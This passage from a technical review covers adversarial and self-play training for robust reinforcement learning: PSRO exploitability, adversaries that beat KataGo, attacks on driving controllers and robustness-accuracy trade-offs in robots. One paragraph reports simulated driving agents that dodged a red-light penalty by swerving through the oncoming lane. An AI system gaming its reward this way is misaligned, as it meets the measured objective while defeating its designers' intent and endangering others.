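PSRO's exploitability can rise as well as fall before the algorithm converges. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a small game in which both players choose from the same three strategies. Strategy 2 beats strategy 1 by 1 point, strategy 3 beats strategy 2 by 2 points, and all other pairings are ties.

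If both players start with strategy 1, each could gain 1 by switching to strategy 2, so exploitability is 2. The double oracle method adds strategy 2 for both players, and both use it in the equilibrium of the restricted game. Each could then gain 2 by switching to strategy 3, so exploitability rises to 4. It falls to zero only after the next round. If the computing budget ran out after the second round, the method would return a more exploitable pair of strategies than it started with.

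An engineer can reduce this risk by saving the strategies from every round and keeping the pair with the lowest measured exploitability. This takes little extra computation because PSRO already trains best responses in every round.

McAleer and colleagues' anytime double oracle method prevents this rise in exploitability. In each round, it chooses the mixture of a player's known strategies with the best worst-case payoff against all opposing strategies, including those not yet in the table. In the second round of the example, each player uses strategy 1 two thirds of the time and strategy 2 one third. An opponent gains 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 with strategy 2 and 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 with strategy 3. Exploitability, summed over both players, is 4/3, down from 2. It can never rise because strategies are never removed, so each player's previous mixture is still available.

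Finding the best guarantee against every opponent is impractical for neural networks. Anytime PSRO instead trains one opponent continuously against a mixture of strategies, while shifting the mixture's weights towards those that do best against that opponent. Its guarantee therefore holds only up to approximation error.

In a simple game with continuous actions, ordinary PSRO's exploitability rose repeatedly, and the method took about 5 million episodes to return to the level of its untrained starting strategies. Anytime PSRO's exploitability rarely rose and stayed lower throughout. On Leduc poker, a simplified card game, the two methods reached similar exploitability with neural networks, but anytime PSRO's curve was much smoother. McAleer and colleagues did not test the methods on robots. GRAD follows ordinary PSRO, so its exploitability may also have risen between rounds.

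### When the search for a best response fails

*NashDreamer* (2026) includes a simple check for attackers that failed to learn. It estimates the exploitability of game-playing agents by training new opponents against them with PPO for a fixed amount of training. In one test on the card game Goofspiel, the new opponents for two of the ten agents earned less on average than the strategy they were supposed to improve on. A true best response can never do worse than the current strategy, so those two searches had failed. Engineers can run this check without extra computation, but a search that passes it may still have missed most of the damage an attacker could do.

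Martin and Sandholm build the search into training. Their methods estimate exploitability at every update and change the strategies to lower the estimate, while training the responses to raise it. In the game with return xy, this moves x and y towards zero instead of in circles around it.

In the version with ten candidate responses per player, every candidate learns at least a little, and higher-ranked ones learn more. If only the best one learned, the others might never improve. An update takes about as long as in ordinary training if there are enough processors to evaluate the candidates in parallel.

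This running estimate is convenient for a stopping rule, but relying on it alone is risky because training lowers it both by making the strategies less exploitable and by moving them to where the current responses work badly. An engineer should confirm the result with new attackers that were not used in training.

### Go programs that stay beatable

The board game Go has provided one of the most thorough tests of repeated adversarial training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) studies KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. Earlier researchers had found that an adversary could beat the program by building a ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo misjudges. Amateurs can easily learn to defend against this trick.

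Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an adversary against each other in nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself until its win rate stopped improving. The adversary then trained against the new version. The final version of KataGo beat all the adversaries from the first eight rounds. Each version quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training against when it examined 256 positions per move.

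The ninth adversary still won 42% of its games against the final version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Training this adversary had taken 26% as much computation as training KataGo. A new adversary, which had not taken part in the nine rounds, used less than 5% as much computation and won 81% of its games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. Both adversaries used variations of the ring trick. KataGo had learned to handle only the particular rings that came up in training.

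A rule to stop this training the first time exploitability measured low would have stopped it too early. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the versions of KataGo they trained against, so its exploitability appeared low. The ninth adversary then beat all of those versions. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training and that KataGo had been no more robust in those rounds.

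Robots may not remain as exploitable as KataGo. A Go opponent can steer the game into unfamiliar positions over many moves, while wind within a budget has less freedom. The attacks on KataGo also took a lot of computation. The new adversary needed about 500 days on a single V100 processor to win 60% of its games at 256 positions per move, which is 600 times as long as GRAD's training run on Hopper. Even so, a controller's success against every adversary it faced in training is weak evidence that its exploitability is low.

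Tseng and colleagues also treat the computation needed to train a successful attacker as a measure of robustness. An engineer could report this figure alongside δ, for example by stating that no attacker trained for up to a quarter as many steps as the controller lowered the controller's return by more than 200. Another group can test this claim. A measured exploitability of 200 is much harder to interpret without a stated attack budget.

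### What a population of opponents adds

Training against many opponents at once might keep a controller from learning to handle only a few particular attacks. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) tested this idea in two small games. In one of them, Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and try to hit each other with a beam. New attackers needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to start beating agents that had trained for 25 million steps by self-play, meaning against copies of themselves.

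Against agents that had trained with 80 opponents, attackers needed almost twice as many steps, an increase of at most 15 million per attacker. But each of the 80 opponents had to train for 25 million steps, as long as the agent itself, which added 2 billion steps to the defender's training.

Longer attacks reversed the result, as attackers that kept training eventually outperformed the agents from the large populations but did worse over time against the self-play agents. An evaluation that stopped at 20 million attacker steps could therefore rank the two kinds of agent differently from one that ran to 50 million. The self-play agents also varied widely, and some were hard to beat at all.

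In the other game, Simple Push, one player tries to work out which of two landmarks its opponent is heading for. Training with two opponents made agents clearly more robust than self-play did, and using 16 gave no further benefit. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the game has only a handful of basic strategies, so two opponents cover them. If the number of opponents a robot needs depends on how many distinct ways there are to make it fall, a small population might be enough. The two games are too simple to settle this.

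*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result in Street Fighter, a fighting video game. Agents trained with PSRO and another population method were mostly harder to exploit than an agent trained alone, but new opponents could still learn to beat them.

### How exploitability falls with more training

To choose δ sensibly, an engineer needs to know how much more training each reduction in exploitability takes. The few published measurements come from games. *NashDreamer* measures several methods at three equally spaced points in training. The table shows the results for magnetic mirror descent (MMD), which limits how much the strategy changes at each update. The ranges are two standard deviations across ten training runs.

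| Game | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint | Third checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel | 0.789 ± 0.076 | 0.695 ± 0.098 | 0.684 ± 0.067 |
| Battleship | 1.202 ± 0.058 | 0.986 ± 0.100 | 0.831 ± 0.147 |

In Goofspiel, exploitability fell by 0.094 between the first two checkpoints and by 0.011 between the last two, and the second drop was far smaller than the variation between runs. A δ of 0.70 would have stopped an average run at the second checkpoint, and a δ of 0.60 would not have stopped it. In Battleship, the same extra training still lowered exploitability by 0.155, so a schedule that suits one task may be too long or too short for another.

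Exploitability can level off above δ, so a stopping rule also needs a limit on total computation. But further training may still help after exploitability levels off, as Zhang and Sandholm's number game showed.

Changing the training method may lower exploitability more than extending the run. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) calculated exact exploitability in five large games over more than 7,000 training runs. Methods based on the double oracle approach did no better than general-purpose policy gradient methods such as PPO. Because the calculations were exact, weak attackers cannot explain the result. It casts some doubt on whether training against a growing set of opponents, as double oracle methods do, is worth the computation. However, the games had discrete moves, so the ranking could differ for robots.

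*Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) reports that starting training games from positions in existing data let policy gradient methods reach low exploitability within a fixed computing budget, in games where useful positions are hard to find by chance. Starting from these positions can bias the equilibrium the players learn, so the paper also proposes a correction. A robotics team could similarly start some training episodes with the robot already off balance, but it would still have to measure exploitability from the robot's normal starting positions.

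## Whether simulated adversaries resemble real hazards on the road

Low exploitability protects a car only against the disturbances in its threat model. If real crashes have other causes, more training against the adversary does not make the car safer and can make it less safe. In self-driving research, some adversaries alter the steering command, some falsify the positions of nearby cars, and some make another driver aggressive. None of the four studies of designed adversaries below compares its disturbances with records of real crashes.

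### Why a zero-sum adversary may not look for crashes

A zero-sum adversary tries to lower the controller's total return, which for a car usually includes speed and comfort as well as safety. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) object that such an adversary may learn to make the ride slow or jerky instead of causing collisions.

At each step of the simulation, the car's reward is its speed divided by the maximum of 15 metres per second, minus 1 if it collides. Suppose an episode lasts 30 steps unless the car crashes. At 13 metres per second, the car receives about 0.87 per step, or 26 in total. An adversary that halves the car's speed throughout reduces that total by 13. An adversary that causes a crash at step 20 reduces it by 9.7, which is the penalty of 1 plus the 8.7 the car would have received in the last ten steps. A zero-sum adversary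 that could do either would therefore slow the car down.

If the penalty were 100, the same adversary would cause the crash. An engineer could therefore keep the zero-sum game and raise the penalty, although this makes the average return noisier.

Two drivers who collide both lose, so ordinary traffic is not a zero-sum game. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that most successes of self-play come from zero-sum games, while driving is probably general-sum, meaning the players' rewards need not cancel out.

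### An early comparison on an empty road

The lane-keeping study, *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, compared Pinto and colleagues' alternating training with neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) as ways of solving the game between car and adversary. In NFSP, each player learns a best response to the other's average past behaviour instead of its latest strategy. The researchers ran each method with a zero-sum adversary and with one that earned a bonus for keeping its disturbances small.

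Alternating training and ordinary training used about the same computing time. Alternating training started from a controller that had completed 5,000 rounds of ordinary training and added 4,000 smaller rounds against the adversary. Ordinary training continued from 5,000 to 15,000 rounds.

In one test, the researchers limited how fast the steering could change, because the steering of their real test car did not follow commands perfectly. In another, they changed the distance between the axles. Only NFSP with the bonus made the car safer than ordinary training, though it slightly reduced the reward. Across all the tests, the other three combinations were generally less safe and less efficient than ordinary training. The researchers suggest that the adversary became too strong for the controller to recover, so training settled on a poor solution.

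The study had no other cars on the road, so it could not test how the controllers handled traffic. The final tests used a model of the test car rather than the car itself.

### Limiting the adversary to situations a driver could survive

Huang and colleagues address the problem of an adversary that creates impossible situations. Their method, RRL-Stack, treats training as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. The controller commits first, and the adversary then maximises

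α × (−controller's return) + (1 − α) × B,

where B is the best return that any controller could achieve in the same situation. With α = 1, this is the pure worst case. With α = 0.5, the adversary maximises half the difference between B and the controller's return, so it gains nothing from a situation in which every controller fails.

Suppose a car is merging onto a motorway, and another driver can block the lane, cut in closely or leave a gap. The current controller earns 0, 2 and 9 in these situations, and the best possible controller earns 0, 9 and 10. A pure worst-case adversary blocks the lane, and the controller learns nothing from this. With α = 0.5, the three choices are worth 0, 3.5 and 0.5 to the adversary, so it cuts in. Once the controller has learned to earn 8.5 in that situation, cutting in is worth only 0.25, and the adversary must find another weakness.

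Huang and colleagues tested this on a merging task in highway-env, a simple driving simulator. The adversary set the aggressiveness of one other car. After about 20 rounds, a zero-sum adversary had learned to block the main lane before the controller's car could enter it. The controller's car could only run into the end of the ramp. Its reward stayed at the lowest possible value for the rest of training, and training for longer would not have helped.

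The RRL-Stack controller learned to enter the middle lane and then move immediately to the left-hand lane. At aggressiveness levels from 0 to 10, it received a much higher average reward than controllers trained with a zero-sum adversary or with none. However, the other car could drive only in the middle lane, so the controller may simply have learned to escape to the left-hand lane, which on a real motorway also has traffic.

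B covers the whole episode, which matters for defensive driving. A situation with no escape in the last second still counts as solvable if the car could have avoided it by slowing down earlier. But B is only an estimate, made by training a separate controller in the adversary's current environment. If that controller misses a way out, the adversary gains little by creating the situation, and training may leave out a hazard that a good driver could survive.

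In a second task, landing a simulated spacecraft whose engines responded late, α values of 0.4 and 0.5 worked well, but 0.6 made the controller too cautious. Setting α automatically during training worked about as well as the best fixed values.

RRL-Stack needs extra computation to train the separate controller in every round. The main controller's update also accounts for the adversary's response, which involves second derivatives. The number of second derivatives grows with the square of the number of weights, so a policy with 10,000 weights has 100 million. Huang and colleagues suggest approximations but leave them to future work. They do not report training times or collision rates, so readers cannot tell how much each extra hour of training improved safety.

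### An adversary rewarded only for collisions

Fan and colleagues' method, IGCARL (Intelligent General-sum Constrained Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), gives the adversary a reward of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, so the adversary gets no reward for making the car slow or uncomfortable.

The controller observes its car's speed and heading, as well as the distance, direction and velocity of the six nearest cars. As in PA-AD, the adversary picks a target action at each step, and a separate search looks for false observations that make the controller take it. Here the action is an acceleration, such as speeding up when the car should brake. Because the adversary learns over whole episodes, it can set up a crash over several steps.

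The controller trains under two constraints. When its observations are accurate, it must choose actions that the adversary's network rates as unlikely to end in a collision. It must also choose similar actions with and without a perturbation, much as with the SA-Reg penalty.

The car had to make an unprotected left turn across oncoming traffic in the traffic simulator SUMO. Training ran for 3,000 episodes of at most 30 steps each, or at most 90,000 steps in total, on a machine with one RTX 4090 graphics card. Fan and colleagues do not give the training time. The table shows the percentage of turns the car completed without a collision. SAC is ordinary training, FNI is a method designed for safety but not to resist attacks, and DARRL is an earlier robust method.

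| Method | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 100.0 | 99.2 | 35.4 | 6.5 |
| FNI | 100.0 | 90.4 | 50.3 | 7.0 |
| DARRL | 98.5 | 97.4 | 57.3 | 68.2 |
| IGCARL | 100.0 | 96.0 | 74.5 | 87.2 |

Fan and colleagues report that IGCARL raises the success rate by at least 27.9% over earlier methods. This is a relative increase. At ε = 0.05, the rate rose 19 percentage points, from 68.17% to 87.17%. At ε = 0.03, the lead was 17 points, a relative increase of 30.1%. The "at least" claim holds only for these two values of ε. At ε = 0.01, IGCARL did slightly worse than DARRL and ordinary SAC. The collision rate is a more informative measure of safety, and it fell from 31.8% to 12.8% at ε = 0.05.

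Both robust methods did better at ε = 0.05 than at ε = 0.03, although a larger perturbation budget should only help the adversary. If the same controllers were tested at both budgets, the attack at 0.05 must have missed harmful perturbations. If separate controllers were trained for each budget, training may have worked better at 0.05.

The comparison also does not show that a general-sum adversary is better than a zero-sum one. DARRL's adversary already aims at collisions but plans only one step at a time, and none of the other baselines trains against a zero-sum adversary. IGCARL's lead could come from planning attacks over several steps or from the two constraints.

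This adversary resembles a hacker who knows the policy's network and can alter its inputs at every step, whereas sensor errors caused by rain or wear do not depend on the policy. Random errors of a similar size changed IGCARL's actions less than DARRL's, but Fan and colleagues do not report whether such errors caused any collisions.

### A few well-timed attacks

Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* that constant interference is unrealistic because danger in driving is concentrated in a few moments. They also argue that a controller under permanent attack sees too little normal driving to learn it well. Their method, CARRL (criticality-aware robust reinforcement learning), lets the adversary attack in at most 5 of an episode's 30 steps. The adversary has to learn when to attack as well as how, and is rewarded only for collisions.

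This leaves the controller with few examples of attacks to learn from. CARRL therefore stores attacked and normal steps separately and draws half of each training batch from each store. It also limits how much an attack may change the controller's choice of action.

Wei and colleagues again used left turns in SUMO and the same type of graphics card, and again gave no training times. The table shows collision rates as percentages and the average speed without attacks. SAC-Lag is SAC with a safety constraint.

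| Method | No attack | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.07 | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.0 | 82.2 | 87.3 | 90.0 | 12.97 |
| SAC-Lag | 3.7 | 31.8 | 50.5 | 61.3 | 12.68 |
| DARRL | 18.3 | 51.8 | 57.8 | 65.2 | 12.73 |
| CARRL | 0.0 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 38.7 | 10.98 |

Wei and colleagues report that CARRL reduces the collision rate by at least 22.66%. This figure is in percentage points, unlike the 27.9% for IGCARL. It is the difference between SAC-Lag's 61.33% and CARRL's 38.67% at ε = 0.07, a relative reduction of 37%. Comparing the two headline figures directly would wrongly suggest that IGCARL had the larger gain over its strongest baseline.

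CARRL also drove 15% more slowly than PPO without disturbances. A slower car has more time to react, so part of the gain may come from general caution rather than from recognising critical moments.

The results do not show which of the two methods is better, because Wei and colleagues left IGCARL out of their comparison, although several of them had worked on it. The results for DARRL differ widely between the two studies. Without attacks, it completed 98.5% of turns in the first study and 81.7% in the second. At ε = 0.05, it completed 68.2% when the adversary could attack at every step and 42.2% when the adversary could attack at five steps. The simulated traffic followed different driving models, which may explain part of the difference, and DARRL may also have been a weaker baseline in the second study.

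Wei and colleagues trained a version of CARRL against an adversary with no limit on the number of attacks, to test whether a focus on rare attacks leaves the controller vulnerable to constant ones. When both versions faced constant attacks, the original had a collision rate 26.83% lower, but its success rate was also slightly lower. More of the original's episodes must therefore have ended with the car neither crashing nor finishing the turn. Stopping may be the right response to unreliable sensors, but stopping halfway across oncoming traffic is unsafe.

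In both SUMO studies, the adversary falsifies what the car senses about other vehicles, while those vehicles drive according to standard traffic models. The tests therefore cover misperception but not drunk drivers, sudden lane changes or people running into the road.

### Self-play without a designed adversary

Another approach is to fill the simulator with many kinds of drivers that all learn at once. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) did this in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, using a simulator called GIGAFLOW. One network controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 in each simulated world. Each agent has its own destination and its own reward weights, which set how much collisions, red lights and comfort count in its reward. Some drive cautiously, some tend to run red lights and a few will drive against the traffic. Agents cannot observe each other's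 destinations or weights, so they have to allow for unexpected behaviour.

In GIGAFLOW, hazards arise because drivers with different aims share the road, not because any driver has the task of causing crashes. These hazards become harder to handle as the drivers improve. Most of the resulting data is uneventful, so GIGAFLOW discards up to 80% of it and keeps the steps at which an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected. This addresses the same shortage of critical moments as CARRL's separate stores, but without an adversary.

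A full GIGAFLOW training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, equivalent to 9,500 years of driving, in more than a trillion steps. IGCARL's training used over ten million times fewer steps, although GIGAFLOW's total counts every road user separately. The GIGAFLOW run took less than 10 days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the reported cost of under $5 per million kilometres, it would have cost less than $8,000.

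Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy on three driving benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training on any of them. It outperformed the best earlier specialist on each. On Waymax, which recreates scenes from recorded traffic, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers judged that the policy could have avoided only five of these and attributed the rest to the benchmark, for example because another car swerved into the policy's car or because the scenario began with a collision already under way. Other groups might classify the collisions differently, since real drivers sometimes swerve too.

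In a longer simulation, GIGAFLOW's drivers averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. The researchers compare this with one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for human drivers in the United States, and as many as one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco. The figures do not show that the policy is safer than people, because every simulated driver was a copy of the policy set to prioritise safety, and the researchers had reduced the random errors in how cars moved.

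Self-play on this scale also does not search for the worst case. KataGo learned mainly from self-play, yet trained attackers could beat it. None of the three driving benchmarks includes an attacker trained to exploit the policy's weaknesses. Such an attacker could therefore be a useful test of GIGAFLOW, even if it was not needed in training.

### An attempt to build on GIGAFLOW

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar policies on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the policies in a real car. Each policy trained for 8 to 10 days on a single B200 graphics processor. On one set of CARLA routes, their two policies scored 30 and 29, compared with 93 for GIGAFLOW. The score combines route completion with penalties for infractions.

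Their networks were about a tenth of the size of GIGAFLOW's and trained on 630 and 57 years of driving instead of 9,500, so the result does not refute GIGAFLOW's. The individual failures still show how training in a simulator can produce the wrong behavior. In the training simulator, a red light was a line across the lane entering the junction, and a car lost reward for crossing it. Some cars avoided the penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane. This accounted for 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected in CARLA. Most of the others occurred because the two simulators had different rules.

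The policies also relied on other drivers to cooperate. In 63 test scenarios, a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line would have collided if neither changed speed. The cars never collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way. That works when both cars run the same policy, but a human driver on the main road would expect to go first. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies such differences from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads.

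Small physical differences also mattered. In early experiments, cars took sharp bends at speeds that real tyres could not sustain, so the researchers limited the available friction. They also varied each car's steering and acceleration by up to 10% from the commanded values, without giving the policy the size of the change. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress when moved to CARLA, a different simulator, because they steered too much or too little.

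### From the simulator to the road

None of these studies reports how its controller performed in a real car. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say their policy needs methods for transfer from simulation before anyone can make claims about the physical world. GIGAFLOW also largely leaves out perception and gives the policy noisy positions and speeds of nearby road users. Sisask and colleagues' policies assume perfect observation, and the researchers want to add hidden objects and detection errors before using the policies in Tartu.

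Newer work is starting to close this gap. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains policies on simulated camera images and reports that their driving behaviour transfers to real-world observations after a small adaptation of the perception system. This addresses the difference between simulated and real images, but not whether people react to the car as simulated drivers do.

A more direct test of a designed adversary would be to train two controllers for the same number of hours, one with the adversary and one without, and then run both through reconstructions of real crashes. CARLA's test scenarios already come close to this because they follow a US government classification of the events that lead to crashes. Fan and colleagues and Wei and colleagues tested their controllers only on left turns in SUMO, mainly against the kind of attack those controllers were trained to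 resist.

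## What robust training takes from a robot's ordinary performance

Making a robot more robust can worsen its ordinary performance as well as require more computation. In several experiments, robust controllers worked less well than ordinary ones when nothing disturbed them, and longer training did not eliminate the difference. The size of this loss depends heavily on the method, and some methods largely avoid it.

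### Why guarding against the worst case makes a policy cautious

A worst-case objective does not account for how often the worst case occurs. Suppose a robot's fast gait scores 100 undisturbed and 20 when someone shoves the robot, while its slow gait scores 60 and 50. The worst-case objective selects the slow gait because its worst score is higher. But if someone shoves the robot on 1% of trips, the fast gait averages 99.2 and the slow one 59.9. The slow gait has the higher average only if shoves happen on more than 57% of trips. The robot might slow down only for shoves if it could predict them, but it usually can't, so it walks slowly all the time.

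Unreliable observations have a similar effect. Suppose a robot must stop whenever it is within 20 cm of an obstacle, and its distance reading may be wrong by up to 10 cm. To be safe in every case, it has to stop whenever the reading is below 30 cm, even if the reading is nearly always right, so it may never move in a narrow corridor.

Schott and colleagues show an extreme case in a small grid world with one rewarded goal and several cells that end the episode with a penalty. Ordinary planning finds a path to the goal, but planning for the worst permitted change in the dynamics makes the agent so risk-averse that it avoids that path.

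### A wheeled robot that followed its operator

*Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) measured this loss on a physical robot. The robot followed a person from about one metre away, and the person switched it on and off with gestures. One network recognised the gestures in camera images. Another turned a scan of 541 laser distance measurements (LiDAR) into one of seven commands, such as stay, forward or backward. Both networks learned from labelled examples rather than rewards.

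The researchers altered the gesture network's training images to mislead it, changing each colour value by up to ε on a scale from 0 to 255. Across seven test scenarios, the ordinary network and the one trained at ε = 1 each misread two gestures. The network trained at ε = 2 misread 18, although people cannot see changes that small. Accuracy on unaltered validation images fell from 98.4% for the ordinary network to 92.8% at ε = 1 and 71.9% at ε = 2.

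The adversarially trained networks did not become very robust either. On altered training images, their accuracy was 52.0% at ε = 1 and 32.5% at ε = 2. The latter is about chance for three classes. The researchers had retrained only the last few layers to avoid overfitting, which may have left the networks too little freedom to learn a robust solution.

Training for the LiDAR network aimed to guarantee that the robot would never drive forward into an obstacle. It computed limits on the network's output for whole ranges of scans, much as SA-Reg does with convex relaxation. At safety level 1, the network must not choose a forward command if three neighbouring rays at the front measure less than 20 cm, whatever the other rays measure up to 3 metres. At level 2, one such short ray is enough to rule out a forward command. Level 3 extends the range of the other rays to 4 metres.

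| Safety level | Validation accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The level 1 robot failed to drive around boxes and along a narrow hallway. The level 2 robot failed in both places and at a gate. All the failures happened while the robot was moving forward, in situations close to those where the rule forbids moving forward. The ordinary network completed every scenario, but the researchers could construct a scan that made it choose "forward" with a large object 10 cm ahead. A run-time filter, which checks each command before the motors carry it out, could enforce the same rule without retraining the network.

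Lechner and colleagues (2021) also prove that, under certain assumptions, a network trained this way makes errors at least as large outside the protected situations as inside them. The theorem compares one network's errors in two sets of situations, so it does not by itself show that an ordinary network would do better. The evidence for that comes mainly from the experiment, which covered one robot and seven scenarios.

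### A follow-up with 456 models

*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) tested whether newer training techniques remove the loss of ordinary performance, using 456 models on three tasks. The techniques included larger networks, smoother activation functions, different training settings and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Another was adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which adds harmful noise to the network's weights during training.

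In the driving task, a network learned from a human driver to predict the curve of the road from camera images. The researchers then let it steer in a simulator built from real recordings, with 100 runs each in summer, winter, autumn and at night. The training data came only from summer and winter. Most ordinarily trained models completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road, while no model trained against large perturbations could drive safely. Adversarial training made the networks robust to tiny changes in pixels but worsened their driving in autumn and at night, especially in autumn.

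The gesture task used new test images that resembled the robot's working conditions. The table shows accuracy on these images and accuracy on separate validation images under an attack with ε = 8.

| Network | Training | Under attack | Without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Ordinary | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| ResNet50 | Adversarial, ε = 2 | 55.3% | 76.0% |
| Small transformer | Ordinary | 0.8% | 94.1% |
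| Large transformer | Ordinary | 20.8% | 85.9% |
| Large transformer | Adversarial, ε = 8, with AWP | 89.7% | 88.9% |

Lechner and colleagues (2022) conclude in their abstract that the loss of nominal accuracy outweighs the improved robustness by an order of magnitude. The ResNet50 in the table lost 17.5 points of nominal accuracy and gained 53 points of robustness, so the conclusion does not mean that a network loses ten points of accuracy for each point of robustness it gains. Elsewhere, the paper compares the loss from adversarial training with the much smaller improvements, of only a few points, from the newer techniques.

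Whether a loss of 17.5 points is worth a gain of 53 depends on how often someone attacks the robot. The adversarially trained ResNet50 would have higher overall accuracy only if an attacker altered more than about 25% of the images. The large transformer with AWP would overtake the best ordinary network at about 5.5%. These estimates are rough because the two accuracies come from different images, but even 5.5% is high for a robot that hardly anyone attacks. Adversarial training does not always lower nominal accuracy, since the large transformer was more accurate without attacks after adversarial training than after ordinary training.

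The LiDAR results are the most direct evidence that more computation may not recover the lost performance. Lechner and colleagues (2022) trained the ordinary networks for 20 passes through the data and the networks with safety guarantees for 2,000. They also made the networks up to 16 times as large. The best accuracy with a guarantee was 78.7%, compared with 85.2% for an ordinary network of the same size. The physical tests had suggested that the robot needs more than 80% accuracy to work acceptably.

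### From labelled examples to reinforcement learning

These results do not carry over directly to reinforcement learning. The gesture networks learned from about 1,800 images of nearly 200,000 numbers each. A simulator can keep producing new data, and a simulated robot's state usually has at most a few hundred numbers. Lechner and colleagues (2022) cite a theorem that a network needs at least n × d parameters to smoothly fit n examples of d numbers each. The gesture images would therefore require about 359 million parameters, more than the largest network they tested had. The LiDAR scans would require only about 1.5 million, and two of the tested networks had well over that, so network size does not explain the whole loss of performance.

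Unlike a classifier, which has to label whatever image it receives, a reinforcement learning policy can also avoid situations in which it is vulnerable, for example by staying away from an edge. But avoiding danger is itself a form of caution, and a policy's mistakes can accumulate over an episode.

In reinforcement learning experiments, some robust training methods do greatly reduce ordinary performance. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* compares ordinary PPO with PPO trained against the strongest observation attack the researchers could find during training. The table gives each policy's nominal return followed by its lowest return under six attacks. BARPO (Bilevel Adversarially Robust Policy Optimization) is the paper's own method.

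| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| Adversarial | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| Adversarial plus ordinary objective | 3,699 / 1,130 | 4,206 / 2,496 | 4,997 / 1,086 | 5,390 / 1,185 |
| BARPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

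Plain adversarial training lowered nominal return by amounts ranging from 32% on Hopper to 72% on HalfCheetah. When the researchers added the ordinary PPO objective, the HalfCheetah policy recovered nearly all of its nominal return and its worst-case return stayed the same, so that level of robustness did not require the large loss. In the same tests, SA-Reg had a nominal return of 5,367 on Ant, almost the same as ordinary PPO. GRAD also showed no obvious loss, with a return of 6,047 on an undamaged HalfCheetah.

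### Policies that get stuck

The paper on BARPO attributes the loss of ordinary performance mainly to the way training searches for a policy. The paper assumes that a permitted perturbation never changes which action is best. If so, the best robust policy is also the best ordinary policy, and robustness does not, in principle, have to reduce ordinary performance.

Policy gradient methods improve a policy in small steps and can stop where no small change helps. The strongest adversary sharply lowers the return of vulnerable policies. If every path from a slow, robust policy to a fast, robust one passes through vulnerable policies, training may stop at the slow one. In one very simple problem, training from about a third of all starting policies got stuck this way, and running the same training for longer would not have helped.

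BARPO's adversary searches for the observation that most changes the policy's choice of action, even if the change does little harm, rather than the one that most lowers the return. The policy learns to earn a high return despite these observations. SA-Reg searches for similar observations but penalises the change in action directly. BARPO also uses the ordinary PPO objective, which favours high nominal returns.

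Without the ordinary objective, BARPO's adversary raised the nominal return by 75% to 156% over plain adversarial training. The worst-case return also rose on all four robots, though by only about 4% on Hopper. With the ordinary objective, BARPO's nominal return was 7% below ordinary PPO's on Ant, 4% below on HalfCheetah and higher on the other two robots. Its worst-case return was higher than those of SA-Reg, RADIAL and WocaR-RL on all four robots. However, adding the ordinary objective lowered BARPO's worst-case return on Walker2d and HalfCheetah. With that objective, the standard deviation of the worst-case return on HalfCheetah was 1,593, half the return itself, so some episodes still had low returns.

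This explanation assumes that a disturbance does not change the best action. If it does, as when ice makes a shorter route unsafe, a robust policy has to take the longer route, and better optimisation cannot remove the resulting loss in nominal return.

### Restraining the adversary

Schott and colleagues address the same problem by keeping a chosen fraction α of the gap between the worst-case and undisturbed returns within the robot's reach. For each state and action, the best achievable return under an attack must be at least

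α × (return without attack) + (1 − α) × (return under the strongest attack).

If the best achievable returns in these two cases are 100 and 20 and α is 0.6, a return of at least 68 must still be achievable under the attack.

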